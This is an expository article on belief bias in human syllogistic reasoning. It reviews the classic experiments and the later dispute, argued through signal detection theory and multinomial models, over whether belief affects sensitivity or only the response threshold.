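# Belief bias in reasoning and how its strength depends on difficulty

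## What belief bias is and the experiments that established it

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than by whether it follows from the premises. Psychologists have studied it since the 1920s, mostly by giving people syllogisms and asking whether the conclusion follows. People usually accept conclusions they think are true far more readily than conclusions they think are false, even after the experimenter has told them to take the premises as given and use nothing else.

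The effect is easy to reproduce. It is less clear whether it gets stronger when the reasoning gets harder, because "harder" and "stronger" can each mean several different things. It seems natural to expect a stronger bias, since someone who cannot work out the logic has little to go on except what they already believe.

### Validity, truth and the syllogism

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, even if the premises and conclusion are actually false. *Motivated Reasoning and Response Bias* (Trippas, 2013), a doctoral thesis from Plymouth University, gives this example: all sentences contain words and all words contain letters, so all sentences contain letters. Swapping "sentences" and "letters" produces an absurd argument (all letters contain words, all words contain sentences, so all letters contain sentences), but it is still valid because its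 form has not changed.

An argument can also be invalid when its conclusion is true. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Is Logical Isn't Always True* gives roughly this example: all psychological scientists conduct empirical research, William James conducts empirical research, so James is a psychological scientist. All three statements are true, but the argument is invalid. Chemists also conduct empirical research, and the premises don't rule out that James was a chemist.

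Most belief-bias experiments use syllogisms. A syllogism relates three categories through two premises and a conclusion, and each statement takes one of four forms: "all A are B", "no A are B", "some A are B" or "some A are not B". One category, the middle term, appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. Logicians call the combination of statement types the syllogism's mood and the position of the middle term its figure. Trippas counts 512 possible syllogisms, of which only 27 are valid. Syllogisms appeal to psychologists because logic determines the right answer, whatever words the experimenter puts in place of A, B and C.

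In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) built arguments in sets of four. One set concerns cigarettes.

| Type | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are inexpensive | Some addictive things are inexpensive | Some addictive things are not cigarettes |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are inexpensive | Some cigarettes are inexpensive | Some cigarettes are not addictive |
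| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are inexpensive | Some cigarettes are inexpensive | Some addictive things are not cigarettes |
| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are inexpensive | Some addictive things are inexpensive | Some cigarettes are not addictive |

In the valid, believable argument, no cigarettes are inexpensive but some addictive things are, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The valid, unbelievable argument has the same form, with cigarettes and addictive things swapped. The conclusion of the invalid, believable argument is true, but it does not follow from the premises. Suppose the only addictive things were certain expensive cigarettes, and some other cigarettes were cheap and not addictive. Both premises would hold, yet every addictive thing would be a cigarette.

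Psychologists use the term "conflict problem" when logic and belief lead to different answers, because the argument is either valid but unbelievable or invalid but believable. The two conflict problems in the cigarette set have the same two premises and differ only in the order of the terms in the conclusion. A reader who relies on belief will therefore accept the invalid conclusion and reject the valid one.

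Belief bias is narrower than two better-known relatives. Confirmation bias concerns which evidence people look for and how they weigh it, whereas in a belief-bias experiment the whole argument is already on the page. Motivated reasoning in the everyday sense involves a wish: PsyPost's *New research demonstrates that political ideology can taint logical reasoning* (2022) describes left-leaning and right-leaning participants who each did worse on syllogisms whose correct answer went against their own side. Few people have any stake in whether some addictive things are not cigarettes, and the bias appears anyway. (Confusingly, Trippas uses "motivated reasoning" for something more specific, the tendency to reason better when a conclusion is unbelievable.)

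### The early studies, and why people doubted them

The experimental work in English starts with Wilkins in 1928. Wallace (1970), in *Reasoning Ability in Subjects of High Intelligence*, describes Wilkins's test in detail. It put the same kinds of argument into four kinds of material. The first used everyday words with conclusions that were neither obviously true nor obviously false, such as a claim that all Mary's cats are black. The second used letters, and the third used unfamiliar or invented words. The fourth used what Wilkins called "suggestive" material, in which the truth of the conclusion mostly conflicted with the validity of the argument. Students did best with the everyday words. They did worse when belief and logic disagreed, but they also did worse with letters and strange words, where no belief could interfere.

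Parrott (1967), in *The Effects of Premise Content on Accuracy and Solution Time*, was not convinced by the comparison. Wilkins, then an advanced graduate student, had decided for herself which statements counted as suggestive, and she may not have shared her undergraduates' sense of what is plausible. Parrott also thought that the familiar and suggestive parts did not match exactly in logical form (Wallace describes them as identical), and pointed out that Wilkins had done little statistical analysis.

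Fifteen years later, Janis and Frick (1943) reported a cleaner study in *The relationship between attitudes toward conclusions and errors in judging logical validity*. They gave 19 people a reasoning test and then asked them whether they agreed with each conclusion. Participants tended to accept invalid arguments when they agreed with the conclusion and to reject valid ones when they did not. Wallace regards this result as well established because the arguments were proper syllogisms and the experimenters measured attitudes instead of guessing them. However, the sample was small, and judging that a conclusion followed may have made participants more likely to say afterward that they agreed with it.

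The 1940s studies of emotional reasoning hold up less well. Morgan and Morton compared neutral arguments with arguments on controversial topics in 1944, and Wallace criticizes nearly every part of the comparison. Morgan and Morton did not measure what their participants believed. Their neutral arguments used letters, which Wilkins had already shown to be hard, and their controversial ones were wordier and contained terms like "most" and "usually" that invite people to judge likelihood. Lefford's 1946 study looked more impressive, with about 74% of participants scoring under 10 points out of 100 on emotional items and fewer than 10% scoring that low on neutral ones. But Wallace noticed that the two halves of the test also differed in how often the truth of the conclusion agreed with the validity of the argument. Parrott had people rate Lefford's premises on a seven-point scale, where higher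 numbers meant falser, and they rated the emotional premises significantly less true (a mean of 3.97 against 2.31). The effect Lefford attributed to emotion may therefore have been due to belief.

Evans and colleagues described the problems with this literature in their introduction. Some studies had found only weak effects and had not tested them for significance. Others used badly worded problems, or asked the same people to rate believability and validity in one session.

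A more interesting objection was that people might not be ignoring logic at all. The psychologist Mary Henle had argued in 1962 that most errors come from people changing the problem, for instance by restating a premise or adding one, and then reasoning correctly about the changed version. Revlin, Leirer and colleagues (1980) turned this into a testable model in *The belief-bias effect in formal reasoning*. They proposed that people who read "all A are B" also assume the reverse, "all B are A", unless their knowledge of the world stops them. Nobody goes from "all horses are animals" to "all animals are horses", but people do make this reversal with less familiar categories. Wilkins had already found that 26% of her students, told that all good students score highly on intelligence tests, would infer that all high scorers are good students.

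One example that Revlin and colleagues discuss has two premises: all Russians are Bolsheviks, and some Bolsheviks are undemocratic people. It does not follow that some undemocratic people are Russian, because the undemocratic Bolsheviks might all come from somewhere else. But a reader who takes the first premise to mean that all Bolsheviks are also Russians can reach that conclusion by valid logic. Earlier researchers would have attributed the error to prejudice about Russians.

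In their first experiment, Revlin and colleagues asked 26 students to estimate how much of one category fell within another, and vice versa. They used these estimates to predict each student's responses to syllogisms about the same categories. On problems where reversing a premise changes the answer, students who believed the reversed statement chose the predicted wrong conclusion 82% of the time, compared with 49% for the other students. Overall, the predictions were correct for about 80% of decisions.

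Their second experiment bears more directly on belief bias. It used premises for which reversal makes no difference, and varied whether the correct conclusion was true. The 25 students were right 83% of the time when logic and belief agreed, and about 67% of the time when they conflicted. The difference was statistically significant, but Revlin and colleagues called the effect "quite limited". They had some grounds for this, because five students made 72% of the errors in which someone picked the believed conclusion, and those five made the same kind of error when they must have disbelieved the conclusion.

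Evans and colleagues thought, with good reason, that this experiment had understated the bias. Students chose from five answers, and on at least one conflict problem the logically correct answer was also true. Its premises were that no U.S. governors belong to the "Harem Club" and that some Arabian sheiks do. The supposedly tempting answer was that no sheiks are governors, but the correct answer, that some sheiks are not governors, is just as true, so choosing it is little evidence that a student overrode a belief. Most of the problems were also valid, and there was evidence from 1967 that belief matters more for invalid arguments. On the valid problems, the correct answer was also the one favoured by "atmosphere", the habit of choosing a conclusion worded like the premises (a "not" in the premises draws people to a "not" in the conclusion), so a student could score well on them without using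 logic.

### The 1983 experiments

Evans and colleagues addressed each of these objections in three experiments at Plymouth Polytechnic. They used only premises of the types "no A are B" and "some A are B", which can be reversed without error. If no cigarettes are inexpensive, for example, then no inexpensive things are cigarettes. On Revlin's account, belief bias should therefore have disappeared. Every conclusion took the form "some ... are not ...", which atmosphere favours equally in all four problem types. Participants saw a single conclusion and answered yes or no, and half of the arguments were invalid.

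A separate group of people rated the conclusions for believability on a scale from 1 to 7. The believable conclusions in the main set averaged between 5.75 and 6.44. The unbelievable ones, which were the same sentences with their terms swapped, averaged between 2.75 and 3.81. They were more doubtful than outrageous, since their ratings were only about a point below the middle of the scale.

In Experiment 1, 24 undergraduates each solved four problems, one of each type. To make the task less artificial, the experimenters embedded the premises in passages of about 80 words that read like news articles. One passage included, among remarks about guard dogs and public concern, the premises that no highly trained dogs are vicious and that some police dogs are vicious. Participants then had to judge whether it follows that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs. This conclusion does not follow,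 although it is surely true. The experimenters told participants to assume that everything in the passage was true, to say yes only if the conclusion necessarily followed, and to take their time. Afterwards, participants explained each answer aloud.

Experiment 2 tested whether the procedure in Experiment 1 had produced the result. It had 64 participants in four groups of 16. One group read the premises without the passage, another thought aloud while working, and another did not have to talk. The experimenters also balanced the order of terms in the conclusions, because people tend to prefer conclusions that run in a particular direction, and all the valid conclusions in Experiment 1 had run that way.

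In every valid problem so far, the word "some" had gone with the same category in the premise and the conclusion, and in the invalid problems it never had, so people might have looked logical by accident when they were only matching words. Thirty-two first-year psychology students each solved eight problems in Experiment 3, with half of the problems in a different figure where matching words does not work. Stricter instructions also required participants to answer yes "if, and only if" the conclusion followed.

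The table below shows the acceptance rates, the percentage of answers in which participants said that the conclusion followed. Trippas gives the pooled rates, and the last three columns are calculated from the others.

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Belief effect | Logic effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 people) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 | 65 | 19 | 38 |
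| Experiment 2 (64 people) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 | 38.5 | 34.5 | 29 |
| Experiment 3 (32 people) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 | 49.5 | 35.5 | 23 |
| Pooled | 89 | 56 | 71 | 10 | 47 | 32 | 28 |

The belief effect is the acceptance rate for believable conclusions minus the rate for unbelievable ones. In the pooled figures, believable conclusions average (89 + 71) / 2 = 80% and unbelievable ones (56 + 10) / 2 = 33%, a difference of 47 points. The logic effect is the acceptance rate for valid arguments minus the rate for invalid ones. Valid arguments average 72.5% and invalid ones 40.5%, a difference of 32 points. Participants were therefore sensitive to logic, but on these problems they were more sensitive to whether the conclusion was believable.

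The belief-by-logic interaction is the finding that belief affects acceptance more when the argument is invalid. The pooled belief effect is 61 points for invalid arguments (71 − 10) and 33 points for valid ones (89 − 56), so the interaction is 28 points. Equivalently, validity raises acceptance by 46 points when the conclusion is unbelievable but by only 18 when it is believable, which looks as if people reason better about things they doubt.

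The belief effect and the logic effect were statistically significant in all three experiments. The interaction was significant in the first two and narrowly missed significance in Experiment 3 (p = .067, one-tailed). Evans and colleagues suggest that the stricter instructions in Experiment 3 may have weakened it. That is possible, but stricter instructions would most obviously reduce acceptance of invalid, believable arguments, and acceptance of those was 67% in Experiment 3 and 66% in Experiment 2. It had already fallen from 92% in Experiment 1 to 66% in Experiment 2, with no change in what the instructions said about necessity.

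Experiment 1 was the smallest of the three, and its results differed most from the others. Each participant gave one answer per problem type, so 8% represents two people. The experiment's finding that students accepted an invalid conclusion twice as often as a valid one drawn from equivalent premises therefore deserves less weight than the pooled figures. Still, in all three experiments, accuracy on conflict problems, where logic and belief disagreed, was below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants answered 27%, 48% and 43% of these problems correctly, compared with about 90% of the problems where logic and belief agreed.

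Researchers have long disputed how to explain the interaction. In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues name two main candidates: people may check the logic only when a conclusion looks wrong, or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to be necessary. The interaction may also show no difference in reasoning, since percentages mix up how well people tell valid from invalid arguments (their sensitivity) with how strong an argument must seem before they accept it (their response threshold).

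### What people said while they reasoned

Summaries of the 1983 paper tend to leave out the recorded explanations. Evans and colleagues noted whether each explanation mentioned both premises and whether it brought in irrelevant information from the passage or general knowledge.

The clearest pattern came from valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Across the three experiments, people who mentioned both premises correctly accepted the conclusion 79% of the time, compared with 31% for people who did not mention both. However, the explanations may have been excuses. Someone who had rejected a conclusion because it sounded wrong would look for a justification, and could not use the premises because they support the conclusion.

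Evans and colleagues sorted the recordings of participants who thought aloud by whether they mentioned only the conclusion, went from the conclusion to the premises, or went from the premises to the conclusion. On valid, unbelievable problems, 70% of those who mentioned only the conclusion answered according to belief, compared with 48% of those who went from the conclusion to the premises and 30% of those who began with the premises. On invalid, believable problems, the figures were 73%, 78% and 54%, in the same order.

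Belief bias was smallest among people who started from the premises, but more than half of them still accepted an invalid argument when its conclusion was believable. People started from the premises in only about 26% of the recordings, whether or not the conclusion was believable.

These are correlations, so making people start from the premises might not produce the same benefit. Evans and colleagues concluded that the recordings were partly a trace of real reasoning and partly rationalisation. A small group of errors supports the idea that the recordings captured some real reasoning. In Experiment 2, six people accepted a conclusion that was both invalid and unbelievable. All six cited both premises and mentioned nothing irrelevant. They seem to have set their beliefs aside, as instructed, and then got the logic wrong.

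The participants in Experiment 3 could not be divided into logical people and belief-driven people. Each saw two valid problems with unbelievable conclusions, and whether they accepted one conclusion barely predicted whether they accepted the other. Of the 16 people who accepted the conclusion in one figure, nine accepted it in the other. Of the 16 who rejected it in the first figure, eight accepted it in the other. The conflict between logic and belief seems to occur within individuals, who resolve it differently from one problem to the next.

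### Four things "harder" can mean

A reasoning problem can be hard because of its form. If all artists are ballerinas and all ballerinas are cooks, there is only one relevant arrangement to consider, in which every artist is a cook. If the first premise is instead "some artists are ballerinas", a careful reader has to consider at least two, because there may or may not be an artist who is neither a ballerina nor a cook. According to one influential theory, a syllogism is harder when checking it takes several mental models, each representing one situation in which the premises are true.

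Content can make an inference harder even when the form stays the same, as Wilkins found when she replaced everyday words with letters. Which content is harder depends on whether one measures errors or time. Parrott gave 99 undergraduates syllogisms that matched in form but had true premises, false premises, or one of each. They made the fewest errors when both premises were false and the most when the premises were mixed. But when he timed another 24 people, they took longest on the syllogisms with false premises and were fastest on the mixed ones.

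The conditions under which someone reasons can also make the task harder, even when the argument stays the same. An experimenter can set a time limit, or can tie up working memory, the limited capacity for holding information in mind while using it, by giving people something else to remember. Revlin's students had 60 seconds per problem, while the Plymouth students had as long as they wanted, which is another reason to be careful about comparing their results.

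Some people are also better at this than others. Wilkins found a moderate correlation, about .50, between scores on her syllogism test and on a college entrance examination. One of her 69 students had the third-best score on the entrance examination but scored lower than 39 of the others on the syllogisms. General intelligence is therefore an imperfect stand-in for skill at these problems, although many later studies use it as one.

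The four sources of difficulty may not affect belief bias in the same way. A complicated argument form may prevent nearly everyone from finding the logical answer, while a time limit may only stop an able reasoner from making a check she would otherwise have made. Trippas therefore varied complexity and time limits in separate experiments and compared people of higher and lower ability.

Evans and colleagues did not set out to vary any of them. They came closest in Experiment 2, where one group read only the premises instead of having to find them in a passage. Seven of the 16 people in that group accepted the invalid, believable argument, compared with ten of the 16 who read the passage and explained their answers in the same way. This difference of three people is in the direction one would expect if an easier task reduced the influence of belief, but it was not statistically significant.

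## How the size of the bias is measured

Researchers calculate the belief effect, the logic effect and their interaction by subtracting acceptance rates from one another. This assumes that a ten-point difference means the same thing anywhere on the scale, which is doubtful. People who accept half of the arguments can move a long way in either direction, but people who already accept 95% have almost no room to accept more.

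### What the subtraction assumes

The hit rate, H, is the acceptance rate for valid arguments, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the acceptance rate for invalid arguments. The logic effect is H − F.

If H − F is a good measure of logical ability, it should stay the same when a reader becomes more willing to say yes but no better or worse at logic, so H and F must rise by the same number of points. Trippas notes that many researchers relied on this assumption without knowing or acknowledging it.

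Greater willingness to accept conclusions cannot always raise the acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments by the same amount. If someone who accepts 50% of valid arguments and 16% of invalid ones became more willing, and this added 60 points to both rates, they would accept 110% of the valid arguments and 76% of the invalid ones. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) raises the same objection, that the method can predict rates below 0% or above 100%. The valid rate must rise more slowly as it nears 100% while the invalid rate keeps climbing, so the gap between them narrows. Because people accept believable conclusions more often, this narrowing alone would make them look worse at logic when the conclusion is believable, which is the direction of the interaction in the 1983 experiments.

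### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory separates how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart from how ready they are to say yes. It began in radar research, where a blip might be an aircraft or noise, and psychologists adopted it in the 1960s to study perception. Trippas illustrates the problem with a doctor who looks for tumours on X-rays. A doctor who finds nearly all of them may be very good at reading X-rays, or may call almost everything a tumour. To know which, one also has to count the healthy patients the doctor calls ill.

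Applied to reasoning, the theory is that each argument gives the reader an impression of strength on a single scale. The theory doesn't specify where the impression comes from. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but impressions vary, so some invalid arguments seem stronger than some valid ones. In the standard version, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for invalid arguments and one for valid ones. The reader sets a threshold on the scale and accepts every argument above it.

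The simplest form of the theory gives both curves the same spread. Measure the scale in standard deviations, put the average invalid argument at 0 and the average valid argument at d', and call the threshold t. The acceptance rates are then the parts of each curve that lie above the threshold:

H = Φ(d' − t) and F = Φ(−t)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The function z does the reverse and turns a share back into a position on the scale, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Applying z to the two equations gives z(H) = d' − t and z(F) = −t. Subtracting the second from the first removes the threshold altogether:

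d' = z(H) − z(F)

Sensitivity, or d', is the distance between the curves for valid and invalid arguments. Someone with a d' of 0 cannot tell the two kinds of argument apart. With a threshold halfway between the curves, a person answers about 60% of problems correctly when d' is 0.5, 69% when it is 1, 84% when it is 2 and 93% when it is 3.

The usual measure of the threshold is

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

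which works out as t − d'/2, the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A c of 0 means that the reader leans neither way. A negative c means a low threshold and ready acceptance, and a positive c means caution.

### The 1983 results in these terms

The pooled acceptance rates from 1983 give the following values.

| Conclusion | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
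| Believable (89% and 71%) | 1.23 | 0.55 | 0.67 | −0.89 |
| Unbelievable (56% and 10%) | 0.15 | −1.28 | 1.43 | 0.57 |

Participants' threshold for accepting a conclusion was almost one and a half standard deviations lower when it was believable. On these figures, they were also about twice as good at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable, so the 1983 interaction remains when d' replaces percentages. In the separate experiments, d' for believable and unbelievable conclusions was 0 and 1.30, 0.67 and 1.43, and 0.90 and 1.63.

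These numbers still come from pooling the answers of many people, and pooling can distort d'. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues give an example with two people who both have a d' of 1. One is cautious and accepts 31% of valid and 7% of invalid arguments. The other is lenient and accepts 84% and 50%. Their average rates are 57% and 28%, which correspond to a d' of only 0.76. If people's thresholds vary more for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones, pooling will create a difference in d' that no individual has.

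Pooling over people probably accounts for some of the 1983 difference at most. If individual thresholds follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, pooling divides d' by √(1 + s²). Pooling could explain the whole difference, by lowering a true value of 1.43 to 0.67, only if thresholds for believable conclusions had a standard deviation of about 1.9, almost twice that of argument strength, and thresholds for unbelievable conclusions did not vary at all. Nobody can check this directly in Experiment 1, because each participant gave only one answer for each type of problem.

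Pooling over items also distorts the estimates. Suppose that half of the valid arguments in a test are easy (d' = 3) and half are hard (d' = 1). When Trippas, Kellen and colleagues pooled such items and fitted the model, they got a d' of 1.88 instead of the average of 2. The valid curve was also about a third wider than the invalid one, although all the original curves had the same width.

### Two illustrations with invented numbers

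The next two examples use made-up thresholds and sensitivities to show what the theory implies.

In the first, sensitivity is the same for every argument (d' = 1), and belief changes only the threshold. Measured from the average invalid argument, the threshold is −0.6 for believable conclusions and 1.0 for unbelievable ones. (Measured from the midpoint, these are c values of −1.1 and 0.5.)

| Conclusion | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Logic effect |
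|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 95% | 73% | 22 |
| Unbelievable | 50% | 16% | 34 |

The logic effect is 12 points larger for unbelievable conclusions. A researcher looking only at the percentages would report a belief-by-logic interaction and might conclude that people reason better about things they doubt, even though the example assumes they reason equally well about both. A larger sample would only make the spurious interaction more statistically significant. The acceptance rates in this example are fairly close to the real ones, but the interaction is less than half the 28 points in the pooled 1983 figures.

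The second illustration varies difficulty and keeps the thresholds for believable and unbelievable conclusions one unit apart, at c = −0.5 and c = 0.5. Only sensitivity changes, from d' = 3 for easy problems to d' = 0.5 for very hard ones. The last column shows how many percentage points of overall accuracy the reader loses by using two thresholds instead of a single one at the midpoint.

| d' | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Belief effect | Accuracy lost |
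|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 84% | 16% | 2% | 14 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 93% | 69% | 31% | 7% | 24 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 84% | 50% | 50% | 16% | 34 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 40% | 60% | 23% | 37 | 1.1 |

The belief effect rises from 14 points to 37 as the problems get harder, even though belief moves the threshold for accepting an argument by the same amount throughout. When problems are easy, most arguments seem either clearly strong or clearly weak, so few fall between the threshold for believable conclusions and the threshold for unbelievable ones. Many more arguments fall between the two on hard problems because more of them seem moderately strong.

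A larger belief effect on harder problems could therefore mean either that belief has a stronger influence or that the same influence acts on more borderline arguments. The threshold gap could also shrink by more than a third as problems get harder without changing the belief effect. An effect of 24 points requires a threshold gap of 1 when d' is 2, but only about 0.63 when d' is 0.5.

Accuracy follows yet another pattern. The reader in the table loses the most accuracy at d' = 2 and the least on the hardest problems, where there is little accuracy to lose. Many researchers instead compare accuracy on conflict problems with accuracy on problems where logic and belief agree. That difference does not show this pattern, because it combines the same four acceptance rates as the belief effect and always equals it. It therefore rises from 14 to 37 along with the belief effect and provides no independent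 evidence.

When the two thresholds lie equally far on either side of the midpoint, as in this table, there is no interaction at any level of difficulty. The first illustration showed an interaction because the threshold for believable conclusions was further from the midpoint than the threshold for unbelievable ones. So whether a change in threshold alone produces an interaction depends on where people put their thresholds, which can differ between experiments.

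### ROC curves

This method depends on whether the two bell curves describe people's impressions well. Researchers test this with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at several levels of willingness to accept a conclusion.

Researchers usually get several levels from one person by asking for confidence ratings. After deciding whether an argument is valid, the participant says how sure they are, and the experimenter combines the two answers into a rating from 1 (very sure that it is invalid) to 6 (very sure that it is valid). For the first point on the curve, the experimenter counts only the 6s as acceptances, as if the participant had been extremely cautious. The 5s are added for the second point, the 4s for the third, and so on until every answer counts as an acceptance and both rates reach 100%.

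All points on one curve represent the same sensitivity with different thresholds. A curve that bows further towards the top left corner (many hits, few false alarms) represents better sensitivity. If belief only changes the threshold, the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions should lie on the same curve, with the believable ones further up and to the right. If belief changes sensitivity, the two sets of points should lie on different curves.

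The right measure also depends on the shape of the curve. Subtracting percentages is justified if the curve is a straight line with a slope of 1 (H = F + a constant). Bell curves produce a bowed line instead. If the two bell curves have the same spread, the line is also symmetrical, and a single pair of rates is enough to calculate sensitivity. If valid arguments vary more in apparent strength than invalid ones, the line is lopsided and d' changes with the threshold, although it is meant to stay constant. Researchers then use a related measure, d<sub>a</sub>, which allows for unequal spreads but requires confidence ratings or similar data.

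### The dispute over whether belief affects sensitivity

Klauer, Musch and Naumer (2000), in *On Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning*, tried to separate reasoning from willingness to accept with a different kind of model. A multinomial model has no scale of strength. It treats each answer as the result of a few all-or-nothing steps, each with some probability. In its simplest form, a reader detects whether an argument is valid with probability D and then always answers correctly. Otherwise the reader guesses, and says yes with probability g. This gives

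H = D + (1 − D)g and F = (1 − D)g

so that H − F = D, however often the reader guesses yes. Under this model the ROC is a straight line, and subtracting percentages is the right thing to do. The pooled 1983 figures would mean that people detected the logic of 18% of arguments with believable conclusions and 46% of those with unbelievable ones. When they failed to detect it, they guessed yes 87% of the time for believable conclusions and 19% of the time for unbelievable ones.

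Readers may be better at detecting validity than invalidity, or the reverse. If D can differ across all four types of problem and g can differ between believable and unbelievable conclusions, there are six unknowns, but an ordinary belief-bias experiment supplies only four acceptance rates from which to estimate them. When Klauer and colleagues applied their model to 22 earlier studies, they found that the studies' designs provided too little data to decide between the competing explanations. They therefore ran new experiments that also varied people's willingness to accept conclusions, and the results still favoured the view that belief affects how well people tell valid from invalid arguments.

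Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) disagreed in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect With ROCs*. They ran three experiments with syllogisms and collected confidence ratings. The traditional analysis of acceptance rates showed the familiar three effects, including the interaction. But the ROCs were curved, so that analysis did not suit the data. The points for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay along roughly the same curve. They fitted a signal detection model that allowed unequal spreads. Forcing sensitivity to be the same for both kinds of conclusion did not make the model fit significantly worse, but forcing the thresholds to be the same did. They concluded that belief bias is only a response bias, a change in people's willingness to accept a conclusion. If they were right, researchers had spent decades explaining an artefact, since nearly all theories of belief bias were built to explain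 why people reason better about unbelievable conclusions.

In 2011, Klauer and Kellen argued in reply that the ROC is straight for plain yes-or-no answers, which most belief-bias studies had used, and that a multinomial model can reproduce the curve in the ratings if it includes a suitable account of how people use the rating scale. For example, someone may detect that an argument is valid and still choose "fairly sure" out of habit. According to Trippas, their model fitted the 2010 data better than the signal detection model and showed an effect of belief on accuracy. Dube, Rotello and Heit answered with simulations indicating that the multinomial model fitted better because it was more flexible. A more flexible model can fit the random noise in a set of data, so a better fit is not by itself a reason to believe it. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues later described the results from the curved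 version of the multinomial model as similar to the signal detection result, so the two sides may have been closer than the exchange suggests.

### The 2018 meta-analysis

The most thorough attempt to settle the matter had authors from both sides, including Dube. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues collected the raw answers of 993 participants from 22 data sets with confidence ratings. (These are not the 22 studies of Klauer and colleagues.) They fitted a hierarchical model instead of pooling the answers. Such a model estimates separate values for each person, type of syllogism and study, on the assumption that people resemble one another to some degree.

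Sensitivity was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, with largely overlapping 95% intervals of 0.46 to 0.78 and 0.52 to 0.83. After the data were taken into account, a difference within 0.01 of zero was about seven times as probable as before. This factor depends partly on the range of differences the researchers allowed for at the start, and the intervals are compatible with a modest real difference. But a doubling of sensitivity, as in the pooled 1983 figures, looks very unlikely for the average reader in these studies.

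The two sensitivity values appear to leave out the factor of √2 in the formula for d<sub>a</sub>, so they need correcting before they are compared with d' values from other studies. Putting the averages and spreads published with them into the formula gives about 0.89 and 0.96. The correction does not affect the comparison between believable and unbelievable conclusions.

The meta-analysis also found that the ROCs were close to symmetrical. The spread for valid arguments was 1.06 times the spread for invalid ones when conclusions were believable and 1.09 times when they were unbelievable, and both intervals included 1. When the researchers deliberately ignored differences between people and between syllogisms, the second figure rose to 1.21, with an interval that excluded 1. They think that ignoring these differences produced the asymmetrical curves in earlier reports, including that of Dube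 and colleagues. They also tested symmetry without confidence ratings, by asking 125 people online to pick the only valid argument, or the only invalid one, from a set of two, three or four. If the curve is symmetrical, people should do equally well at both tasks, and they roughly did (64% and 60% with two arguments, 43% and 43% with three, 38% and 34% with four).

Ordinary d' seems to work for yes-or-no answers, so researchers can use it to reanalyse old experiments if they still have each person's answers. This result does not validate d' values calculated from published averages, such as those for 1983 above.

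The meta-analysis does not prove that belief never affects sensitivity, because an average can hide opposite effects. One large study included scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. The 111 people who solved at least one problem had a d' of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. The 71 who solved none had values of 0.49 and 0.55. Better reasoners thus showed the traditional pattern, while weaker reasoners showed no clear difference or a slight one in the other direction. This is only one study, and the division into two groups is crude, but the results suggest that the effect of belief on sensitivity may differ between people.

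The other reason is that the data sets are similar in difficulty. Only one of the 22 used simple syllogisms, and the other 21 drew on the same 16 argument forms, so they cannot show whether the effect of belief on sensitivity depends on difficulty. Trippas, Handley and Verde reported that it does in *The SDT model of belief bias* (2013). Participants in confidence-rating studies also judge many syllogisms, up to 64 each, whereas those in the 1983 experiments judged four or eight. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues suggest that people may approach a long series of problems differently from a short one, and that this could explain part of the disagreement with Klauer and colleagues, whose participants judged as few as eight.

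### A lower threshold or stronger-looking arguments

Even if belief does not change sensitivity, "response bias" may be the wrong name for its effect. Suppose a believable conclusion makes every argument, valid or not, seem one unit stronger, while the threshold stays the same. The acceptance rates will be exactly the same as if the threshold had dropped by one unit. In the standard model, only the distance between the threshold and the curves affects the answers, so c is the same whichever of them moved. The two changes differ psychologically, because a lower threshold means that readers are less demanding about conclusions they believe, while a shift in the curves means that the arguments seem stronger to them.

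Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to separate these explanations. Most experiments present believable and unbelievable conclusions in random order, so the first explanation requires readers to move their threshold from one problem to the next. Research on recognition memory suggests that people often don't do this. Stephens and colleagues therefore gave 38 students a mixture of both kinds of conclusion, 40 students only believable ones, and 39 students only unbelievable ones.

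They reasoned that if belief makes arguments look stronger, a group that sees only believable conclusions will find all of its arguments strong and set a high threshold for accepting them. A group that sees only unbelievable conclusions will find its arguments weaker and set a lower threshold. Each threshold will be in the same place relative to the group's own pair of curves, so the two groups should have the same acceptance rates. If belief changes the threshold itself, the acceptance rates should still differ.

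| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same people saw both kinds | 83% | 71% | 56% | 37% |
| Separate groups | 82% | 75% | 58% | 34% |

The belief effect was about 15 points in both designs, much smaller than the 47 points in the pooled 1983 data.

Stephens and colleagues analysed the ratings with a new two-step model. Participants had clicked "valid" or "invalid" before rating their confidence, and ROCs from such tasks tend to have a kink where the two sets of ratings meet. In the model, people base the first decision on their original impression of an argument's strength and the second on a noisy memory of it, which explains the kink. Letting sensitivity differ between believable and unbelievable conclusions did not improve the model's fit in either experiment, but letting the threshold differ improved it a great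 deal. The same researchers drew the same conclusion at greater length in *Belief bias is response bias* (2019).

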